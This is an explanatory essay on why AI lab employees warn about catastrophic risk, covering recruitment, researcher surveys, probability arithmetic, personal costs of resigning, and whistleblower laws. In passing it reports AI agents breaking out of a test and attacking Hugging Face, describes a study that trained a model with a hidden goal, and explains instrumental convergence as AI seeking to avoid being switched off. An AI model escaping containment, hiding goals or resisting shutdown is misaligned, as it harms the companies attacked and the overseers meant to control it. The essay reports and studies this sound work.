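The scale of the predicted harm is unusual but not unique. Szilard's petition warned of devastation from a weapon that governments would choose to use. The AI critics mainly fear that a machine will cause a disaster nobody chose. The closest parallel is mirror life, which might spread through the world's ecosystems after a single escape. The biologists who warned about it also believed that the worst case could include human extinction.

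But their demands were very different. The 38 biologists wanted nobody to build a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it was safe. Among AI insiders, Robinson asked for something similar before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, and some of Axios' anonymous sources wanted all training of new models to stop. The 1,300 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down later. AI therefore has unusually many insiders who describe an extreme danger, but most of them have signed a fairly mild request.

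## What AI researchers believed before they joined

Most dissenters in other industries learned of the danger after they started work. Gregory Minor had designed reactor controls for years before a fire at an Alabama plant shook his confidence, and Frances Haugen collected her evidence inside Facebook. But many of AI's critics were afraid of AI before a lab hired them. If the labs mainly recruited such people, that would help explain why so many of their staff issue warnings. It would also make each warning weaker evidence of danger, because the person might have said the same thing before seeing an unreleased model.

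### What the founders feared

Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten months later he helped found OpenAI. OpenAI (2015) was calmer in its founding announcement, saying that human-level AI might benefit society enormously or "damage society if built or used incorrectly". It also said that the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests, and that it hoped to become that institution.

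OpenAI's announcement seems to have been edited since 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI as saying on its website that it wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprints the same wording. OpenAI's own copy now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely".

DeepMind's founders were worried too. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his greatest fear for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

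Anthropic went further and planned around this fear. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. If safe AI is easy to build, existing methods will mostly be enough. If it is difficult but possible, Anthropic will look for better methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the company will collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world can stop dangerous AI from being built. Anthropic had told recruits that it might one day have to give the kind of warning its employees Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks gave in 2026, when they said nobody knew how to align superintelligence.

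### Recruits who shared the fear

The idea that AI might wipe out humanity spread among researchers through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the web forum LessWrong, according to a syndicated article on NDTV. LessWrong is the home of the rationalists, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes a large overlap between rationalists and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good with their time and money. Preventing global catastrophes is one of effective altruists' main causes.

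Anthropic has close ties to these groups. Dario Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, but he and his sister Daniela once shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's best-known organisations. Karnofsky later married Daniela and now works at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived in the house at some point.

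Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But Anthropic then had somewhere between 940 and 5,300 employees, so 30 people were between 0.6% and 3.2% of its staff. Many other employees may share the movement's views without going to its conferences, but the figure doesn't show that most of them share those views.

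Recruits from outside these circles also had fair warning. In May 2023, the heads of the three leading labs signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it too. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The center wanted to make it easier to talk about extreme risks and to show people who took them seriously how many others did. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

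Anthropic had about 300 employees at the end of 2023. Even if none of them has left since, at least

(5,300 − 300) ÷ 5,300 ≈ 94%

of its staff in September 2026 had joined after their chief executive publicly endorsed a warning about extinction. Some joined because of the warning and others for the pay, and nobody has published figures that would separate them.

### How worried other researchers are

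Fear of AI is also common outside the labs. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted replied. It randomly divided participants into groups and asked each group a slightly different question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave the probability of | Median | Mean |
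|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median in the last row should be lower than the median in the first, but it is higher. Many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind, and the wording of the question affected their answers.

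AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, and in both the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. Respondents in 2022 saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and it seems to have made researchers expect powerful AI sooner without making the typical researcher think it more dangerous. These figures are now three years old and may not reflect what researchers believe today.

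In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that the least worried were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, which would be another selection effect.

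Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who studies the history of industry, rejects such surveys altogether in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He sees no reason to think that collecting researchers' guesses reveals anything about when superhuman AI will arrive. His objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. But the surveys can still measure what researchers believe, and the selection explanation depends only on those beliefs.

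No one has surveyed a random sample of lab staff with the same question. The closest substitute is a poll about progress, which Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191*. In it, 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, though they could expect that without being afraid of it.

### Why a careful lab attracts worried people

Anthropic argued in 2023 that even people who think AI might kill everyone had reason to build it, because someone would build it anyway and safety researchers could do their best work only with the most advanced models. It said that large models behave differently from small ones, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems might not appear until systems were close to human level.

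In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an example of this reasoning in practice. Hubinger was trying to train a version of Claude with one goal that users knew about and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether the standard methods for making a model behave would remove the hidden goal, which he could only test properly on a capable model.

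In late 2026, The Week's *Anthropic* summarised Amodei's position as a belief that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on Anthropic building it before less responsible competitors do. For anyone who accepts both claims, the danger is a reason to work at Anthropic. Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project for much the same reason, fearing that Germany would build a bomb.

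In notes on Anthropic's *Core Views*, the programmer and designer Andy Matuschak found the company's case unpersuasive because it never discussed incentives. He pointed out that founders, funders and employees would all gain from moving faster, so a claim that they would resist the incentive needed a much longer defence.

The argument for joining also depends on the lab being more careful than its rivals. An engineer who came for the salary can ignore evidence that it isn't, but someone who came to make AI safer loses their main reason for being there and is left speeding up something they think could be catastrophic. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, but in a statement printed by the New York Post (2024), he said he quit OpenAI because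 he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

He told Fortune that the many safety researchers who left OpenAI around the same time had not coordinated but were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

After Jacob Coxon resigned, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that if this continued, the labs would gradually lose their worried staff and keep the cheerful ones. That had not happened at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026. The company reported that departures it regretted amounted to only 1% of its staff over the previous 12 months. The figure depends on which departures a company counts as regretted, but it suggests that most of Anthropic's worried employees were still there.

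### Do people leave because of new evidence?

The rival explanation is that insiders speak out because they see alarming things at work. If so, departures and warnings should follow new capabilities or dangerous incidents, whereas if broken trust matters more, they should follow disputes over how a company behaves.

| When | Who | Stated concern | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | Machines more intelligent than people | New capabilities |
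| April–May 2024 | Kokotajlo and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Leaders' priorities | A governance dispute |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | A business decision |
| 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski leaves OpenAI and Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind | Military contracts | A business decision |
| July 2026 | About 1,300 people sign "Pacing the Frontier" | AI that automates AI research | New capabilities and the Hugging Face attack |
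| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | A race to self-improving AI | New capabilities, an incident and lost faith in regulation |
| October 2026 | David Robinson leaves OpenAI | Weak safety culture | Incidents and a rush of launches |

From 2024 to the spring of 2026, people left mostly because of how their companies behaved. That summer, AI capabilities and incidents became much more prominent reasons. A dozen employees described the change to The Irish Times in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the July attack to discuss what to do. Coxon told NPR in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that his concern came from seeing firsthand how fast the systems were improving.

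The table uses people's stated reasons because dates alone would prove very little. The 12 major launches that Robinson worked on at OpenAI came at a rate of between three and four a year. Suppose that three labs together have ten such launches a year, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given resignation is

1 − e^(−10 × 30/365) ≈ 56%

so more than half of all resignations would follow closely on a new model even if no one ever resigned because of one. There is also no complete list of departures to test. The table includes only people who explained themselves and became well known for it.

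Evidence and selection probably work together. Someone who already believes that AI could escape human control will take AI agents breaking out of a test much more seriously than a colleague who sees a software bug. But selection doesn't explain some of the recent critics. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, said Robinson had not arrived with "pre-formed opinions about existential risk" and was not, as far as he knew, an effective altruist. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that he posted this a few hours before Coxon resigned, so he was not reacting to the resignation.

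### What a warning proves

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the person would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that a lab's next model is seriously dangerous, and then one of the lab's researchers warns you about it.

This researcher has feared AI since university. She would have a 60% chance of speaking out if the model were dangerous and a 50% chance if it were safe, which makes her warning only 1.2 times likelier if the danger is real. After hearing it, you should put the chance of danger at

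(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.06 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 12%

Now suppose the warning came from a colleague who joined to do interesting mathematics and had never worried about AI. He would have a 10% chance of speaking out if the model were dangerous and a 2% chance if it were safe. His warning is five times likelier if the danger is real, and the calculation becomes

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.010 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 36%

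The two might use exactly the same words and be equally sincere. Her warning moves you less because you could have predicted it.

Selection weakens some statements much more than others, though. A researcher who chose Anthropic or OpenAI because it seemed careful was not predisposed to call it reckless. Kokotajlo more or less believed that AI was dangerous when he joined OpenAI, but when he says that its leaders could not be trusted, he is reporting that he changed his mind. Selection also matters little for claims that outsiders can check, such as whether OpenAI gave its safety team the computing power it had promised.

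### Witnesses who share their sources

Many weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if the people who give them reached their views separately. Ten warnings, each 1.2 times likelier if the danger is real, would together be

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times likelier. Starting from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, they would raise the chance of danger to

6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 9) ≈ 41%

But if nine of the ten had simply accepted what the tenth told them, the answer would still be 12%.

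Lab researchers fall somewhere in between. Many read the same books and forums before they were hired. The Irish Times describes employees of rival companies discussing Coxon's posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", which confirms that he described his colleagues' opinions accurately. It also means that his resignation and their agreement are largely the same piece of evidence. Similarly, when three friends left General Electric together, their departures were not three separate findings about reactors.

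Researchers at different labs see different unreleased models, so their observations can be independent even when their theories are not. When they all rely on one source, such as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, outsiders can read that source themselves instead of counting how many people cite it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of the AI companies have long suspected that the warnings are good for business. On the day the "Statement on AI Risk" appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules may also help a rich company, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,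 of lobbying to capture the regulation of the industry.

Altman's record gives the critics some support. He called AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity when he was about to raise money for a nonprofit that would guard against it. In late 2023, with a successful product to sell, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his long essay on AI's future the next year did not mention extinction. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but the timing was convenient. Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture. He thinks this is partly why the public dismissed the danger for so long.

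If fear sold AI, however, more companies would use fear to sell it. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have been similarly relaxed. All three companies have made a great deal of money from AI.

The marketing theory also explains employees' behavior poorly. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, he did not know that he would keep his equity. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his stock there had vested, has pledged to donate his equity. Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, although sincere people can be wrong.

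Support for binding rules is another test, and the employees do better on it than their companies. More than 100 current and former lab staff supported California's SB 1047, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic has asked for regulation, but Mowshowitz judged the draft bill it circulated in Congress in 2026 to be weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. A company might propose a weaker bill because it wanted rules mainly to hurt its rivals, or because it was afraid of AI but disliked some details of the existing bill.

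### Or the creed of a subculture?

Cal Newport makes nearly the opposite accusation. He thinks the danger comes from one kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions on what they may do. Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Since profit can't explain why they carry on, he suspects a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he takes from the writer Adam Becker. On his account, people at the labs believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and they see themselves as its prophets.

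Newport may underestimate the commercial motive, because an agent that can work alone for days is also worth a lot to customers. But unlike the marketing theory, his theory explains why researchers with nothing to sell talk this way among themselves.

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that since the First World War, people in Western countries have repeatedly expected technology to end civilisation, whether through bombers, overpopulation or nuclear winter. In his account, intellectuals show each time that a disaster is possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers start saying that it will come soon, without explaining the steps in between. After waiting 20 or 30 years, the public loses interest. He believes that Yudkowsky's warnings followed this pattern and inspired Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei to found the labs.

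The history is a good reason to ask for the missing steps, and Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction deserves a separate technical assessment. It is weaker as a statistical argument, because some of the disasters on his list were avoided partly because governments acted on the warnings, as he acknowledges in describing the pollution controls of the 1970s. Also, no one would survive to compile a track record that included a correct prediction of human extinction.

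Both versions of this objection apply best to people who absorbed the fear when young and then looked for a job. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, did neither. He spent decades at a university working on the technology that the labs now sell. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he admits to "somehow looking the other way".

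When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed anyway. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at reasoning. He had expected that to require new ideas, but the improvement seemed to come mainly from more computing power and data. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

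Bengio had strong reasons to resist this conclusion. He writes that people who have built a career on doing good find it painful to consider that their work might be very destructive, and that they tend to look for reassuring arguments instead. His warning is closer to that of the mathematician in the invented example than to the lifelong worrier's. He did have some connection to the worried community, since OpenAI listed him as an adviser in its 2015 announcement. Famous converts are also easier to notice than people who looked at the same evidence and stayed calm, such as LeCun, who did not change his mind after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

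## What it costs AI staff to speak out

Employees who spoke out in older industries often suffered serious consequences. Jeffrey Wigand ended up earning about a tenth of his tobacco salary, and more than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample faced retaliation. AI researchers can lose as much money as Wigand did, or more, but many would still have enough to live on comfortably, and other employers want to hire them. That could help explain why lab staff, even if they are no braver, speak out more often than cigarette chemists did.

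### Savings and share sales

For most of their history OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies, so employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises at a set price. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. The average was about $11 million each, but around 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. Without them, the average is lower:

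75 × $30 million = $2.25 billion

($6.6 billion − $2.25 billion) ÷ 525 ≈ $8.3 million

Even allowing for inflation, that is more than Wigand's tobacco salary would have paid him in ten years.

Most of OpenAI's staff did not share in this. Employees had to hold their shares for two years before selling, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, and most had joined more recently than that. Another chance came soon, in August 2026, when OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (Rahmoune (2026), *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*).

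Anthropic arranged a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion in employee shares in early 2026, open to current and former staff with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Fewer people sold than investors hoped, and SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributes this to confidence in the company. Those who kept their shares have a financial reason not to criticise Anthropic, even after they leave. If someone with $5 million in shares persuades governments to slow AI down and the share price falls by 20% as a result, they lose $1 million.

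### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has saved $5 million. She resigns with a public warning, gives up $600,000 of shares that have not vested, and takes a nonprofit job that pays $250,000 a year less. Over three years she loses

$600,000 + 3 × $250,000 = $1,350,000

$1,350,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 27% of her wealth

Now take a tobacco executive with $500,000 saved. He goes from earning $300,000 a year to earning $30,000 as a teacher, and pays $280,000 to lawyers. Over six years he loses

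6 × $270,000 + $280,000 = $1,900,000

$1,900,000 ÷ $500,000 = 380% of his wealth

Most of his loss is income he never receives, so he does not end up $1.4 million in debt. After paying his lawyers, he has $220,000 left, enough to replace his lost salary for about ten months. He is financially ruined, but she still has enough to buy a house in most of the country.

Daniel Kokotajlo's position in 2024 was much closer to the executive's. He expected to lose about $2 million, at least 85% of his family's net worth, which would have left at most

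$2,000,000 ÷ 0.85 − $2,000,000 ≈ $350,000

The man who did most to expose OpenAI's exit agreement went ahead anyway, more than a year before the company's big share sale. The incentive explanation therefore fits the many warnings in 2026 better than it fits him.

### Other jobs

AI researchers are in high demand. Mint reports that OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical jobs, and that Meta offered a few top researchers packages worth $300 million in 2025. People with such prospects have less reason to fear losing one job. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after publicly criticising OpenAI, whereas the US government could end J. Robert Oppenheimer's influence on nuclear policy just by revoking his clearance.

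A job at a rival lab is less of an option for someone who thinks nobody should be building the technology. Jacob Coxon condemned both OpenAI and Anthropic, so moving to Google would seem inconsistent.

Staff who leave AI companies can work at nonprofits. Joe Benton went to METR, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, and Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project. Much of the money in this field comes from a few rich donors. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so some of the people paying for scrutiny of the labs have had a stake in one.

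Lab employees may become important donors. Some sellers in OpenAI's 2025 share sale put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which commit money to charity before the donor chooses which charities will get it.

A sceptic could say this gives insiders a reason to exaggerate. Donors who fear AI want to hire people who fear it too, and a former lab employee with a frightening story can expect interviews, speaking invitations and perhaps a book contract.

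But researchers earn far more by staying at a lab than by leaving for a nonprofit. The researcher in the example loses $1.35 million over three years, or $450,000 a year. To break even, she would have to earn that much from books and lectures on top of her new salary. A few famous critics might manage it, but nobody could count on it when resigning, and most people who leave never become famous. Employees who stay also have a reason to believe comforting things about their work, and many more people stay than leave.

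The sceptic's point is stronger about what critics say later. Someone whose job is to warn about AI would risk their income and standing by deciding the danger was small. A speech made on resigning from a well-paid job is therefore better evidence of sincere fear than the same person's warnings in their fifth year at a nonprofit.

### A public ready to listen

A week after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll that month, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many have promised to investigate technology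 companies.

Some of this attention has little to do with the insiders' warnings. Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill* (2026) says lawmakers were heeding warnings from Coxon and other former AI workers, but the only AI-related bill the House voted on that week, which passed 417 to 3, dealt with electricity prices near data centres. President Donald Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Senator John Kennedy wanted to require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies, but told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections.

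Public attention can protect even a critic who fails to change the law. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first press report. A company that punishes a well-known critic also risks making the criticism more believable.

Money makes it easier for employees who are already worried to speak out, but savings, good job prospects and press attention cannot fully explain why AI has so many critics. Facebook's staff had all three, and because its shares have traded publicly since 2012, they did not have to wait for a tender offer to sell. Yet they left and condemned the company at roughly a quarter or a fifth of the rate at the AI labs.

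### What they can still lose

Shares usually vest over several years, so an employee who resigns gives up any unvested shares. At a fast-growing lab, these may be worth much more than when the company granted them. Even vested shares can give an employer power over former staff, because a private company decides who may take part in its tender offers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this dependence helps labs get employees to sign restrictive agreements. However, OpenAI and Anthropic let former employees take part in their recent tender offers, and a company loses most of this power once its shares trade on a stock exchange.

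Confidentiality agreements still bind the former staff whom OpenAI released from its non-disparagement clause. A former employee can say there is a 10% chance of human extinction, but may face a lawsuit for publishing the test results that estimate is based on.

Foreign researchers can also lose the right to stay in the United States. Someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer, get a different visa or leave. A researcher with several job offers can meet this deadline, but one who wants to spend a year writing about why nobody should do the work cannot, even with $5 million in savings.

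Retaliation is difficult to prove. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister within weeks of her objections to a product launch, but denies any connection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason, and that everyone still at the company can see this. Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI also disagreed about why it fired him in 2024.

Blacklisting, in which companies agree not to hire someone, is even harder to prove, since employers seldom explain why they rejected an applicant. Leike's quick move to Anthropic suggests that criticising one lab did not stop others from hiring him, but he was one of the best-known AI safety researchers, and a junior engineer could not assume the same would happen to them.

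People inside the labs evidently think speaking out is risky. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed it, and began by saying that he was possibly risking his whole career. Axios' sources that November would talk only anonymously. Achiam, however, still worked at OpenAI the following July.

### What California protects

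California's SB 53 is the first American state law to protect AI lab employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee of such a company who has good reason to believe it has violated SB 53 can tell the state attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Under the law, the largest companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make misleading statements about those risks. Companies must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

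A smaller group, called "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Coxon, who was not on a safety team, might not have qualified.

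The danger has to be very large, too. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
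- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to one person. Researchers would also struggle to estimate casualties from a system that behaves in new ways. An employee who isn't sure whether a danger meets the threshold may say nothing.

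SB 53 leaves out contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed them from the bill before it passed. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which for a company with $500 million in revenue is

$10,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.002%

The employee's right to sue for damages is a stronger deterrent, particularly because the company may then have to prove that it had another reason for its decision. SB 53 also requires the largest companies to set up an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and tell the board about reports every quarter. This requirement partly meets the second demand of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

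### European law and the federal bill

The European Union has had a general directive on whistleblowing since 2019, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members. This matters because couples in AI often work at the same companies. In some cases the directive also protects employees who go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

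The directive still protects only people who report a breach or likely breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a danger may be a breach. The directive helps people who work in the EU much more than it helps those in San Francisco or London, where the leading labs have most of their researchers.

No American federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum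 number of casualties for such a danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen, before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company's agents might break out of a test and attack another company. SB 53 would have protected her only if she worked on safety and had good reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The federal bill would have required her only to identify a substantial and specific danger that OpenAI was not dealing with properly.

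| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers dangers that break no law | Only for safety staff, above a high threshold | No | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Protects statements to the press or public | No | In some cases | No |

Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, think the bill is the best proposal so far but want three changes. First, they want it to punish companies for using silencing agreements. The bill only makes these agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower, and employees who don't know that may still obey them. American financial regulators can already fine a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. They also want the bill to protect unpaid outside testers and to state that taking back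 someone's equity counts as retaliation. Under the current text, a court would have to decide whether it does, and doubling a researcher's lost salary might not come close to making up for lost shares.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to its health and labour committee, which Grassley does not chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026),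 and negotiations over the defence bill were unfinished after the elections, according to its *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress passes neither the bill nor the amendment before the new members take their seats in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

### Warnings about things that are legal

Even the federal bill would do little for most of AI's public critics. It protects people who go to a regulator, Congress or a manager, but does not mention social media posts, newspaper essays or filmed interviews. The danger they report must also be specific. A hole in one company's test environment would probably qualify, but a warning that the whole industry is racing towards something it can't control might not. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic and been fired over his posts, neither SB 53 nor the bill would likely have helped him.

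Whistleblower laws work best when other laws regulate what companies do. In December 2025 a group of organisations opposed any deal that would create federal protections for AI whistleblowers in exchange for overriding state AI laws. They argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that without meaningful AI laws, employees would have few violations to report and the authorities little to enforce. California's SB 53 already has this problem. A safety researcher can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, but LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless the company has broken the law.

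Congress could protect public warnings as well. Employers would object that they should not have to keep paying someone who publicly calls the company a menace, and that colleagues may find such a person hard to work with. The usual objection to whistleblowing, that it exposes trade secrets, is much weaker here because such warnings contain none. But a law would need some way to tell an honest warning from a grudge, and a court could not easily judge whether it was reasonable to say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. When Evan Hubinger gave such an estimate, his main protection was Anthropic's willingness to tolerate it.
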